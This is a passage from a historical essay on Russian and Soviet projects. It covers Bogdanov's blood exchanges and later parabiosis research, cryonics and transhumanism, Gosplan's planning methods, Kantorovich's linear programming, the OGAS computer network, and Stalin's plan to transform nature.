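These reports are weak evidence of whether the exchanges worked. Bogdanov's volunteers knew what he was giving them, and many shared his hopes. People who feel run down also often recover without treatment. He had no control group of exchanges between people of the same age, with results judged by doctors who did not know which kind of exchange each person had received. Few medical researchers took such precautions in the 1920s, but without them there is no way to tell whether young blood helped the volunteers or they felt better because they expected to.

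In March 1928 Bogdanov, then 53 according to New Humanist, had his twelfth blood exchange, with Lev Koldomasov, a 21-year-old student with tuberculosis and malaria. That evening Bogdanov developed pains, fever and vomiting, and he died on 7 April. Howell gives the cause as acute haemolysis, the rapid destruction of red blood cells. The earlier exchanges may have contributed, because repeated transfusions can make the body produce antibodies against foreign blood. Doctors then knew the main blood groups but not the Rh factor, which researchers first described in 1940.

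Some people suspected that Bogdanov's death was suicide or murder. Morozova, drawing on research by modern physicians, concludes that it was an accident that the medicine of the time could not have prevented. Koldomasov recovered, became a climatologist and lived until the mid-1980s. His recovery alone cannot show whether Bogdanov's blood helped him, because young people with tuberculosis sometimes recovered on their own.

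### What animal experiments have shown

Biologists have since tested Bogdanov's idea by parabiosis, surgically joining two animals so that they share a bloodstream. Aspinall and Lang (2018), in *Interventions to restore appropriate immune function in the elderly*, report that old animals joined to young ones showed less ageing of the heart and better mental performance. But their thymus, an organ that produces immune cells and shrinks with age, did not recover. Aspinall and Lang therefore rule out using a factor in young serum to rejuvenate the immune system.

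A shared bloodstream also gives the old animal the use of a young liver and young kidneys. In 2016 Irina Conboy's team at Berkeley removed this advantage by exchanging half the blood of old and young mice through tubes. Afterwards the old mice repaired muscle better, but the young mice became weaker and grew fewer new brain cells. Bogdanov had thought youth would overcome such harm. In 2020 the same laboratory replaced half of the blood plasma of old mice with salt water and a purified protein, and found similar benefits without young blood. Much of the gain may therefore come from diluting something harmful in old blood.

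Extending lifespan has been harder. In 2014 researchers in Kyiv repeatedly injected ageing mice with plasma from young ones, but the treated mice lived no longer than a control group given salt water. In 2023 an American team joined old mice to young ones for three months and then separated them. These old mice lived up to about 10 percent longer than old mice that had been joined to partners of their own age.

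There is still no good evidence that young blood slows human ageing. The company Ambrosia charged $8,000 for infusions of young plasma until American regulators warned in 2019 that such treatments had no proven benefit. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson received a litre of plasma from his 17-year-old son and stopped when, according to New Humanist, he detected no benefit.

Bogdanov was thus partly right that the old would benefit from exchanging blood with the young, but probably wrong that the young would benefit too. Antibodies in a donor's plasma can protect the recipient for a few weeks, but this is a small benefit if the blood also weakens the recipient, as old blood does in young mice. If the same holds for people, regular exchanges between generations would not make everyone healthier, and a society that wanted them would have to decide whether the old may benefit at the expense of the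 young.

### Ordinary transfusion

After Bogdanov's death, his institute moved away from blood exchanges between old and young people. According to Morozova, it played an important part in building the country's transfusion service. Andrei Vorobiev, who became its director in 1987, organized treatment for victims of disasters such as the 1988 earthquake in Armenia, according to an obituary, *Academician Andrey Ivanovich Vorobiev, 1 November 1928 to 15 June 2020*.

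Soviet surgeons also used blood from the dead to save patients. In 1930 the Moscow surgeon Sergei Yudin treated a man who had cut his wrists and was bleeding to death. Yudin gave him blood from a man who had died a few hours earlier, and the patient survived. Yudin's hospital began to store such blood, and his reports encouraged the Chicago doctor Bernard Fantus to open the first American hospital blood bank in 1937.

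Blood transfusion improved quickly because its failures were easy to see. A patient who has lost two litres of blood usually either recovers or dies within days, so doctors soon learn whether a new way of matching or storing blood works. Treatments for ageing are harder to test because ageing takes decades. Someone who feels younger after a blood exchange may believe in it for years, and a researcher may die before finding out whether it extended anyone's life.

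### From a serum to a science of ageing

The physiologist Alexander Bogomolets (1881–1946), Bogdanov's successor at the institute, thought that ageing began in the connective tissue and that people could live to 150. To stimulate this tissue, he made a serum by injecting animals with cells from human spleen and bone marrow and collecting the antibodies they produced. Large doses of such a serum damage the tissue, but he believed that small doses strengthened it. Soviet doctors gave it to wounded soldiers during the Second World War. Trials abroad did not confirm the larger hopes for it, and doctors eventually stopped using it.

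Bogomolets did more lasting good as an organizer than with his serum. In December 1938 he held one of the first national conferences on ageing, in Kyiv, where specialists discussed the causes of ageing and how to prevent premature ageing. *From Kyiv to Vienna* (Scarborough, 2026) calls the serum "somewhat over-hyped" but links the conference to the city's Institute of Gerontology, which his former students helped to found in 1958. The war and the biologist Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics had delayed the work for almost twenty years.

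The institute, which Dmitry Chebotaryov directed from 1961, gave up the idea of defeating death. In 1963 it hosted a World Health Organization seminar at which specialists discussed whether old age is itself a disease. Chebotaryov thought it was not. If it were, he reasoned, every old person would by definition have a fatal illness. But if ageing only makes the body more vulnerable, a doctor can treat an old patient's pneumonia or heart trouble as a separate illness and expect the patient to recover.

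This helped patients whose doctors might otherwise have blamed their complaints on old age. It is less helpful to researchers who want to slow ageing, because regulators license drugs for diseases. Whether ageing is a disease remains an open question. In 2021 the WHO dropped a plan to list "old age" as a diagnosis after critics said it would encourage discrimination.

The seminar also defined middle age as 45–60, "aged" as 60–75, "old" as 75–90 and "very old" as 90 and over. Kyiv researchers distinguished normal ageing from premature ageing, which they blamed largely on a person's work, diet and surroundings. At the time, many American gerontologists focused on genes and cells. Scarborough argues that the Soviet view spread through the WHO and the United Nations and influenced the resolutions of the first World Assembly on Ageing, in Vienna in 1982.

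There is documentary evidence that the age categories had influence. William Ferguson Anderson of Glasgow, who held the world's first chair of geriatric medicine, taught in Kyiv in 1965, and in 1967 he wrote approvingly of the categories and identified their source. The broader claim is harder to establish because British geriatricians had also stressed rehabilitation and social care since the 1930s and 1940s.

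Politics still limited the science. When Kyiv hosted the international congress of gerontology in 1972, KGB agents forcibly removed Zhores Medvedev, a dissident biologist who studied the genetics of ageing. The organizers had disinvited him. Good advice from Kyiv also could not make up for the unhealthy way many Soviet citizens lived. The life expectancy of Soviet men fell by several years between the mid-1960s and about 1980, with heavy drinking and heart disease among the main causes.

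### Freezing the dead

Russians who still wanted to defeat death had to organize themselves, and in 2006 Valeria Pride, a physicist by training, and other transhumanists founded KrioRus, the country's first cryonics company. Its staff replace a dead person's blood with a liquid that limits ice damage, cool the body to −196 degrees Celsius and store it in liquid nitrogen, in the hope that future doctors can revive the person. When The Nation described KrioRus, the company held 71 people from 15 countries and dozens of pets on a volunteer's plot outside Moscow. Clients could choose to preserve only the brain for about a third of the price.

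Cryonics avoids one of Fedorov's difficulties, since nobody has to find the scattered particles of the dead. It also has some scientific support. Doctors routinely thaw frozen human embryos, and in 2023 surgeons in Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that had spent up to 100 days in cryogenic storage. But nobody has revived a whole mammal from such temperatures, and a human brain is much harder to cool and warm evenly than a rat's kidney. Cryonics staff cannot begin until a doctor has declared the client dead, by which time brain damage has usually started.

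The bodies also need people to look after them, perhaps for centuries. Bernstein argues that KrioRus differs from American companies because it began as a cooperative and involves caring for people across generations. The Nation's reviewer doubts this, since Americans also freeze their parents and have to trust strangers in the future. In September 2021, fifteen years after the company was founded, Pride was in a dispute over the bodies with Danila Medvedev, her former husband and co-founder. She tried to move some of the vats by truck, but police stopped the trucks.

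KrioRus offered free cryonic preservation to Svetlana Semenova, who had revived Fedorov's ideas, when she was dying. Her daughter, Anastasia Gacheva, declined on her behalf. According to The Nation, Semenova did not oppose cryonics in principle but would not take part until it was available to everyone, a position that followed Fedorov's.

### Copies and simulations

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, wanted to replace the biological body. Under his 2045 Initiative, launched in 2011, people would control a robot body by thought by 2020, have their brains moved into one by 2025, transfer their personalities to an artificial brain by 2035, and live in hologram-like bodies by 2045. Researchers have made progress on the first stage, and paralysed people can move robotic arms through brain implants. Nobody has come close to achieving the second, whose deadline has passed.

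Alexei Turchin, a Russian transhumanist who also writes about human extinction, has four plans for defeating death. Plan A is to try to stay alive until medicine can stop ageing, and plan B is to arrange cryonics in case that fails. Under plan C, people record as much as possible about themselves so that a future artificial intelligence can reconstruct them. Plan D relies on the possibility that the universe is so large that exact copies of everyone exist elsewhere.

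In "Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection" (2018), Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov also considered how to resurrect people who had left few records. A very powerful artificial intelligence might simulate the past in enough detail to recreate them, filling gaps in the evidence at random. Almost every reconstruction would then be wrong, but they argue that if many civilizations across a vast universe did the same with different random guesses, some would recreate the right person.

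Simulating the dead is cleverer than collecting their dust from graves, but it has a worse version of Fedorov's problem. A peasant who died in 1891 may have left only a name in a parish register, and billions of different possible people would fit that record. Most of the people the machine brought to life would therefore be strangers with invented childhoods. Whoever ran the simulation would also have to decide whether to repeat the famine of 1891, and it would be hard to call that a rescue if its victims had to starve again. Plan C at least costs little, and families can value diaries and recordings even if nobody ever uses them for resurrection.

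### The state and the 150-year life

On 3 September 2025, a live microphone picked up a conversation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Putin suggested through an interpreter that people could keep having their organs replaced, become younger and perhaps achieve immortality. Xi replied that some expected humans to live to 150 within this century, the age that Bogomolets had promised. Putin later confirmed the conversation to reporters but was more cautious, saying that medicine, including organ replacement, gave hope of a longer active life.

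Transplants save many lives, but they are a poor route to immortality. Recipients usually take drugs for the rest of their lives to stop the body from rejecting the organ, and the drugs raise the risk of infection and cancer. Surgery also becomes more dangerous with age, and surgeons cannot replace the brain.

The Russian government had already begun to fund research on ageing. In 2024 the health ministry sent research institutes a letter asking for proposals on topics such as cell ageing, cognitive decline and printing organs from living tissue. The news site Meduza and its partners, which published the letter, reported that scientists had almost no time to reply. The research is part of a national project on "new health preservation technologies", which started in 2025 and which officials said would help save 175,000 lives by 2030.

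That target is much more modest than immortality and can at least be checked, although officials could make almost any program look successful by choosing how to count the lives saved. In 2024, Putin also ordered that life expectancy rise to 78 by 2030 and 81 by 2036. It was about 73 at the time, and the war in Ukraine was killing large numbers of young men.

Between 2003 and 2019, Russian life expectancy rose from about 65 to 73 without any treatment for ageing, while alcohol consumption fell by roughly 40 percent. The World Health Organization gave much of the credit to higher alcohol prices and limits on sales and advertising.

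## Planning society by science

Soviet planners wanted far more direct control over people than the Russian government had when it raised the price of alcohol and left them to decide how much to drink. They believed that experts could run a whole society much as a manager runs a factory, by measuring its resources, deciding what it needed and assigning the work. Lenin wrote in 1917 that after the revolution the whole of society would become one office and one factory.

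### Bogdanov's science of organization

Bogdanov tried to work out the science that such a society would need, and his blood exchanges were one use of the same theory. He published *Tektology* in three parts between 1913 and 1922. He thought that an army, a living cell and a scientific theory hold together or fall apart for similar reasons, so one science could study them all. He wanted tektology to explain why ten people can together move a log that none of them could move alone, but achieve less than they would separately if they get in each other's way.

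Bogdanov's "law of the least" holds that a system, like a chain, is only as strong as its weakest link. If steel mills raise output by 20 percent but the railways can carry only 5 percent more, much of the new steel will sit in the yard. A planner should therefore look for the bottleneck before setting targets. He also described pairs of parts that correct each other, such as a steam engine and its governor, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. Engineers now call this feedback. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener made it central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Some writers suggest that Wiener had read the German edition of *Tektology*, but nobody has shown that he did.

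Lenin distrusted the philosophy behind these ideas. According to Robert Williams's *The Other Bolsheviks*, Bogdanov held that truth is an "organizing form of human experience" and that Marxism recognizes no eternal truths. In 1909, the year the two men broke with each other, Lenin replied in *Materialism and Empirio-Criticism* that science describes a world that exists whatever people think of it, and that Bogdanov's view made room for religion again.

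Lenin had the stronger philosophical argument, since a bridge with too little steel will fall however its builders organize their experience. But a planner who regards every theory as provisional has much more reason to keep checking it against results than a party that believes it already knows the laws of history. Lenin reissued his book in 1920 with an essay, *Dialectical materialism and the philosophy of dead reaction*, in which the Bolshevik historian Vladimir Nevsky accused Bogdanov of passing off a decaying philosophy as the last word in science. *Tektology* disappeared after the 1920s and was not reprinted until 1989, according to *Aleksandr Bogdanov’s Concept of Revolution and the Organisation of State*.

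Vladimir Bazarov, who had translated Marx's *Capital* with Bogdanov, worked at Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, in the 1920s. He distinguished "genetic" planning, which starts from existing trends, from "teleological" planning, which starts from a goal and works backwards. He thought a plan needed both, whereas Stalin's planners worked mainly from the goals. The secret police arrested Bazarov in 1930.

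### How officials made a plan

The government founded Gosplan in 1921 and launched the first five-year plan in 1928, but in practice the economy ran on annual plans. Officials made one roughly like this:

1. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, chose priorities, such as more steel or more tanks.
2. Gosplan turned the priorities into provisional targets for each industry.
3. Ministries divided the targets among their enterprises.
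4. Enterprises sent back draft plans with requests for materials and workers, and bargained for lower targets and larger supplies.
5. Gosplan compared the supply of each important product with the demand for it, and made changes until the two matched.
6. The government approved the plan, and ministries gave each enterprise its final targets.

Gosplan matched supply with demand using tables called material balances. The table for steel listed output, imports and stocks on one side and all the users on the other. If users needed 110 million tonnes and only 100 million were available, planners could order the mills to make more, tell factories to use less, or cut some users' shares.

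A change to one table required changes to others. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses up 0.05 tonnes of steel. To give builders another 100 tonnes of steel, planners need another 100 tonnes of coal. The mines then need 5 more tonnes of steel, which takes 5 more tonnes of coal, and so on until the total reaches about 105 tonnes of each. The calculation is easy with two products, but Gosplan kept balances for about 2,000 groups of products and had time for only a few rounds of correction. It often closed the remaining gaps by cutting supplies to consumer industries, which helps explain why Soviet shops were short of ordinary goods.

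The economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products. No committee could set a target for each, so most targets covered a whole group of products and used a crude measure such as tonnes, metres or rubles.

### Hidden capacity and heavy chandeliers

Managers earned a large bonus for reaching their target and little or nothing for just missing it. Suppose a factory that could make 120 machines a year has a target of 100. If the manager makes 120, the planners will set next year's target near 120, and a single late delivery could then cost everyone the bonus. A manager who makes 102 can collect the bonus every year.

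Economists call this the ratchet effect. The American economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers after the Second World War, found that they understated what their factories could do, asked for more materials than they needed and hoarded the surplus. They also employed fixers to obtain supplies through favours. Planners knew about the padding, so they routinely raised targets and trimmed requests. A manager who told them the truth would therefore have received an impossible target and too few materials.

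Managers also met their targets in ways that helped nobody. Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan measured output in tonnes. Steel mills rolled their sheets too thick when their targets were in tonnes and too thin when they were in square metres. Pikhorovich (2022) notes in *Glushkov and His Ideas*, an article in a socialist magazine, that the old system could count even badly made surpluses as a gain.

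In 1965 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to fix this with a reform based partly on the ideas of the economist Yevsei Liberman. It made sales and profit the main measures of an enterprise's success. But officials still set prices, so a product could be very profitable just because its official price was too high, which gave managers a reason to make too much of it.

### Kantorovich's prices

Better mathematics could at least help with the balancing. In the late 1930s a laboratory of the state Plywood Trust asked mathematicians in Leningrad how to divide work among its machines. Leonid Kantorovich saw that many other problems had the same form, as he describes in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), the English translation of his 1939 report. He mentioned a province whose planners had spread every crop evenly over all its regions, although barley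 grew better in the north and wheat in the south. In one of his examples, seven machines make an item from two parts. If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, they produce 77 complete items a day. If each kind of machine concentrates on what it does relatively well, the same machines produce 86, or 11 percent more.

This method is now called linear programming. It finds the best mix of activities when inputs are limited and both costs and results grow in proportion to output. Suppose a workshop has 100 boards and 80 hours of labour:

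| | Boards | Hours | Value to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| One chair | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the workshop makes only tables, it can make 50 before it runs out of boards. They are worth 250, and 30 hours go unused. If it makes only chairs, it can make 80 before it runs out of hours. They are worth 240, and 20 boards are left over. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, which uses all the boards and hours and is worth 280.

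With one more board, the best plan would be 21 tables and 59 chairs, for a value of 282, so the extra board is worth 2. With one more hour instead, the best plan would be 19 tables and 62 chairs, for a value of 281, so the extra hour is worth 1. The 2 and the 1 are shadow prices, the amounts by which the best result would improve with one more unit of each scarce input.

Shadow prices also help with new decisions. If someone proposes a bench worth 8 that takes 4 boards and 1 hour, the foreman can turn it down because it would use inputs worth 9. A planner who knew the right shadow prices could send them to every factory and leave many choices to the people there, though the prices would need updating as conditions changed.

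Kantorovich's procedure amounted to finding what he called "resolving multipliers". Van de Panne and Rahnama's *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* shows that it is equivalent to the simplex method with a special rule for choosing each step. The American George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947. Kantorovich had written that most of the problems his procedure solved did not arise under capitalism, but Western companies were soon using linear programming too.

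Soviet economists disliked the multipliers because official Marxism held that only labour creates value. In the workshop, a board counts for twice as much as an hour's work because boards are scarcer relative to their uses. The same reasoning gives a price to land and to the use of machines, which looks a lot like rent and interest, the incomes of landlords and capitalists. According to Econlib, an American economics website, Kantorovich argued that socialist economies should use interest rates to weigh the present against the future. He later recalled that a critic in the 1940s had linked his search for an optimum to Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist whom Mussolini admired. Such a link was dangerous under Stalin. Kantorovich wrote his main book on economics during the war but could not publish it until 1959. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1975.

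He had foreseen the complaint that planners' data would be unreliable. He wrote that someone who takes the larger of two eggs may get a rotten one, but someone who takes the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 will almost certainly do well. This is a good answer if the errors are random. But managers understated what their machines could do, and averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

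Kantorovich also had no doubt that officials would change any procedures that got in the way of a better plan, but he was too optimistic. Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026) quotes a factory manager who turned down a more efficient distribution of pipe orders because his money for wages came with the orders, and narrow pipes brought in more of it. He said that to accept the proposal, "the entire management system would have to be reformed".

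### OGAS, the network that nobody built

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted to reform the whole planning system. Reynolds (2017) reports in *The Soviet web* that by 1960 about 3 million officials were trying to keep track of the economy. According to one forecast, planning would need the entire working population within twenty years. Anatoly Kitov, an army computer scientist, had already proposed that civilian planners share the military's computers, but the authorities had rejected the idea in 1959.

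In 1962 Glushkov proposed the All-State Automated System, which became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. Some 20,000 local computing points would send data to up to 200 regional centres, which would report to a main centre in Moscow. The system would also have let people make payments electronically. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Benjamin Peters, an American historian of the project, compares it to a nervous system for the economy, with the state as the brain. The CIA's concern about Soviet cybernetics alarmed the White House, and according to Reason, one of President Kennedy's assistants wrote a memo about it in October 1962.

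In 1965 the leadership chose Liberman's reform over Glushkov's proposal. e-flux's *The Great Accelerator* repeats Liberman's claim that his plan would cost only as much as the paper it was printed on. The Politburo became interested in Glushkov again after the United States built ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet.

On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented his plan for OGAS, a national computer network, in Stalin's former office in the Kremlin. Brezhnev and Kosygin, his expected supporters, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued that computers could already switch the lights on and off in hen houses and did not need a national network, according to *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016). Garbuzov was rumoured to fear that OGAS would strengthen a rival, the Central Statistical Agency. The Politburo allowed ministries to install computers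 but did not approve the network to connect them. Glushkov kept campaigning for it until he died in 1982.

Reynolds puts the project's cost at 20 billion rubles over 30 years, with a staff of 300,000 operators. Other accounts give a cost of 100 billion or more. The Soviet state was spending roughly 150 billion rubles a year in 1970. Even 100 billion spread over 30 years would have taken about 2 percent of that budget, so cost alone does not explain why the project failed.

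Peters blames the ministries, which drew power from managing their own parts of the economy and would have exposed their figures to rivals on a shared network. In his introduction to the book, in e-flux's *How Not to Network a Nation*, he writes that American researchers built ARPANET with state subsidies and close cooperation, while Soviet institutions competed without rules: "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists."

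The evidence fits well with the view that rivalry among ministries kept OGAS from being built. Kitov's plan failed because the army did not want to share its computers, and ministries that refused to join a national network willingly built their own computer systems. But Soviet technology was also weak. At the start of 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, against 62,500 in the United States. OGAS was also more ambitious than ARPANET, which began by linking a few universities, a much easier task than managing an economy. OGAS might still have failed if the ministries had cooperated.

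If managers had typed the same false figures into a terminal, Moscow would only have received them sooner. Glushkov could have answered that a network recording every delivery and payment would make it harder to lie about goods that factories made and shipped, but it would not have revealed the 18 machines that a cautious manager chose not to make.

Glushkov knew how hard it is to delegate. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in his last days, he says that he gave his deputies responsibility and refused to overrule them, because a director who cancels in five minutes a decision that took hours will ruin the work. His deputies could not bring themselves to give up control in the same way, so this worked with two levels of management but not with three, and the Soviet economy had many more levels than his institute.

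Reynolds also links Glushkov to the cosmists, because Glushkov hoped that people would one day transfer their personalities to a computer. This resembles Fedorov's hopes, but Reynolds does not cite any cosmist writing that Glushkov read.

### What planners cannot know

In 1920, before Gosplan existed, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Suppose engineers can build a railway through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more labour and explosives, and the detour needs more steel and land. To compare the routes, the engineers have to express these in one unit. Market prices provide it, because people who want steel for other purposes bid against the railway. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody bids for them, and the engineers cannot tell which route is cheaper.

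Shadow prices are a strong reply to this, because the workshop could use them to compare boards with hours without selling either. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange gave another reply, suggesting that planners could announce trial prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over. In a 1967 essay he called the market an old-fashioned computing device and said a modern computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

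Friedrich Hayek, who had studied with Mises, thought this missed the main difficulty. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) he argued that the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine overheats on hot days. Much of this knowledge changes daily, and some of it is hard to put into words. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users who have never heard of the mine use less. Hayek later added that competition reveals facts that nobody knew before, such as whether people will buy a new product, so no survey could have collected them in advance.

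Large companies set prices for dealings between their own departments, and Kantorovich's method improved work inside factories, so Econlib goes too far in concluding that Hayek showed prices to be usable only with markets and private property. According to Times Higher Education's review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, some Soviet industries also gained from linear programming. Planning can clearly work for a single organization with a fairly simple goal, but whether it can work for a society depends on how much harder it becomes with size.

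The computation needed for planning grows much faster than the number of quantities planners must decide. In 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi took Nove's 12 million products and assumed that each was needed in 1,000 places, which gave 12 billion quantities. He generously assumed that software could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a second. By the standard estimate, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. Supporters of planning, such as the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, reply that most products use only a few inputs and that a plan need only be nearly optimal, which makes the calculation far quicker. Computers and algorithms have also improved a great deal since 2012, and technology has weakened this objection to planning more than any other.

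Artificial intelligence may weaken Hayek's objection too. In "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI strengthens the case for central control because it can record know-how that used to stay in workers' heads and process much more of it than any manager could. An AI system could read the overheating machine's sensors and the shipper's messages without waiting for anyone to report. It could also estimate hidden capacity by comparing similar factories.

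But people would learn what the system was looking for. In "Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence" (2020), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues that more computing power does not solve this problem, because people change their behavior once they know a planner is using their data. A manager who expects the AI to raise his target when a machine runs well has a reason to run it badly. Businesses also use AI to invent products and change their methods faster, so the planner has more to keep up with.

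AI also does not determine what the plan is for. The linear programming problem started with a table worth 5 and a chair worth 3. In a discussion on P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning*, Gavin Mendel-Gleason points out that society has to set goals somehow before Kantorovich's method can serve them. In markets, buyers set the goals, which gives rich people more say. In the Soviet Union, the Politburo set them. Better computing might help a democratic government reach goals its citizens chose, but it would help the Politburo reach its own goals just as well.

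### Forecasting under an official future

Soviet planners were unusually constrained because the party had already announced what the future would be. Its 1961 program promised that the country would overtake the United States in output per person by 1970 and largely build communism by 1980.

Forecasting nevertheless became a Soviet profession in the late 1960s, called prognostics. Its best-known advocate was Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, a historian who led research on social forecasting at the Academy of Sciences. He distinguished exploratory forecasts, which extend present trends to show what will happen if nobody intervenes, from normative forecasts, which start from a goal and identify ways to reach it. If families keep having fewer children, for example, an exploratory forecast might predict a shortage of workers in thirty years, and a normative one would compare ways to prevent it, such as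 more housing or longer maternity leave. Bestuzhev-Lada later credited Bazarov with having had the same idea in the 1920s.

On this view, a forecast has not failed if people acted on it and so prevented what it predicted. This makes forecasts useful but hard to test, since a forecaster can always say that the warning worked. This approach also requires a government that wants warnings. In 1972 the party purged the sociological institute where Bestuzhev-Lada worked. A few years later the authorities stopped publishing figures for infant mortality, which had begun to rise. In 1979 a deputy premier, Vladimir Kirillin, oversaw a gloomy report on the economy's prospects. The leadership shelved it, and he soon lost his post.

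Forecasters could discuss how many engineers the country would need in 1990, but they could not publish a forecast in which communism never arrived or the party lost power, so they had to leave out the most important possibilities. The party had promised communism by 1980, and when that year came, Russians joked that the government had replaced it with the Olympic Games. The forecasters' work still had some value, because it accustomed officials to the idea that more than one future was possible.

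### Hard to Be a God

Soviet science fiction writers could raise questions that the forecasters had to avoid. In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky imagined planners with none of the usual weaknesses. Historians from a peaceful, communist Earth live in disguise on a planet with a roughly medieval society. They have almost unlimited wealth and technology and want nothing for themselves. Their rules allow them to help a little but forbid them to kill.

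One of them, Anton, lives as a nobleman named Rumata in the kingdom of Arkanar, where the minister Don Reba is having poets and scholars murdered. Rumata warns his colleagues that this looks like fascism. They answer that it cannot be, because their theory of history holds that Arkanar has not reached that stage. Rumata is right, and Reba soon hands the city to an even more brutal religious order. The historians have no ministries to quarrel with and no managers lying to them, but they still trust their theory over Rumata's firsthand account.

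Rumata could use his power, but the novel gives good reasons for hesitating. A rebel leader asks him for weapons, and Rumata refuses because he foresees that the rebel's followers would become the new masters. He then asks Budach, a doctor he has rescued, what a wise man would request from God. Budach suggests food for everyone, and Rumata replies that the strong would take it from the weak. Budach suggests punishing the cruel, and Rumata says that others would take their place. When Budach proposes making people love work and knowledge above all else, Rumata wonders whether that would amount to wiping out humanity and replacing it with another.

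Tsiolkovsky's advanced beings had no such doubts about replacing imperfect life. Budach finally asks God to leave people alone and let them go their own way. Rumata answers that he cannot, because his heart is full of pity.

The novel does not make leaving them alone look right either, since that would mean watching scholars die who could have been saved. Rumata tries to avoid the choice by rescuing individuals, which needs no theory of history and harms nobody. This is the most defensible thing anyone from Earth does in Arkanar, but it does not stop the killing. After Reba's allies murder the woman he loves, Rumata fights his way through the city to the palace with his swords, and his colleagues have to put the whole population to sleep with gas to get him out.

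## Soviet projects to remake nature

The Soviet government set targets for forests, rivers and rainfall as well as for steel. Its projects to remake nature came out of Bolshevik industrial policy, which required electricity, cotton and a grain supply that drought could not interrupt. Their slogans could sound like Fedorov's call for the regulation of nature. Propagandists liked to quote the plant breeder Ivan Michurin, who said that "we cannot wait for favors from Nature" and must take them from her.

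There is little evidence that Fedorov influenced these projects. Josephson's *The Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature* traces them to tsarist schemes for dams and canals, and to engineers who wanted money for their institutes. In 1871, decades before Fedorov's disciples printed his book, a student in Kiev named Yakov Demchenko published a proposal to send Siberian water to the Aral Sea. The strongest link is the novelist Andrei Platonov, who read Fedorov closely and worked as a land-reclamation engineer in Voronezh province in the 1920s, digging ponds and wells. But Platonov did not make national policy, and the drought of 1921 was reason enough for his work.

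### Palchinsky's advice

The mining engineer Peter Palchinsky gave the Soviet government good advice about such projects before most of them began. In 1901 the tsarist authorities sent him to Ukraine to find out why coal production was falling. According to a 1993 Christian Science Monitor review of Loren Graham's *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer*, he sent back tables showing that miners lived four families to a house, on earthen floors. When he tried to publish them, the authorities exiled him to Siberia.

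Palchinsky concluded that nobody can judge an engineering project without considering its workers, because their training, their housing and even the happiness of their families affect whether it succeeds. He also wanted engineers to help decide what to build and where, instead of only solving the technical problems their superiors gave them. After the Revolution he pressed officials to study all the costs of a project and compare it with alternatives. He thought, for example, that the planners of the Dnieper dam should weigh it against smaller dams and coal-fired stations, and count the farmland it would flood. He objected that nobody had properly surveyed the ore at Magnitogorsk, where the government wanted to build a giant steel town far from any coal. The town's best ore had largely run out by the 1970s, and trains had to bring more from Kazakhstan.

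The secret police arrested Palchinsky in 1928 and shot him in 1929 without a public trial. They also shot Nikolai von Meck, a railway expert. Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that the police accused von Meck of recommending heavier trains to wear out the track. In a passage that Executed Today reprints, he adds that a new railway minister soon ordered heavier trains himself, and that the authorities then shot the engineers who objected, calling them "limiters". Solzhenitsyn was a bitter opponent of the regime, but the story shows why an engineer might avoid giving an opinion.

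### Forests against drought

A drought in 1946, together with the state's neglect of farming, caused a famine that killed between one and two million people. On 20 October 1948 the party and government responded with what became known as the Great Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature. Farms and forestry workers were to plant about 6 million hectares of trees across the southern steppe within fifteen years, in long belts that would shield the fields from dry winds. They were also to build some 45,000 ponds and reservoirs.

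The planners had good reasons to expect tree belts to help. The forester Georgy Morozov had planted some in Voronezh province in 1900 and 1901, and Tunyakin and Rybalkina (2019), in *Viability of oak petiolate in complex composition of forest strips*, could still study them more than a century later. The Roosevelt administration had planted 220 million trees on the Great Plains between 1934 and 1942. Belts slow the wind and hold snow on the fields, which leaves more water in the soil. But many Soviet officials also hoped for more rain, and Diggs (2023), in *Soviets Adopt Stalin's Plan for the Transformation of Nature*, finds almost no evidence that belts increase it.

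Russian foresters also knew that a method that works on one site may fail on another. Oldfield, in *Forestry Management and Soviet Environmentalism*, explains that Morozov saw a forest as a community shaped by its climate, soil and terrain, and so thought foresters had to know each site in detail. The government instead adopted Trofim Lysenko's method for every site.

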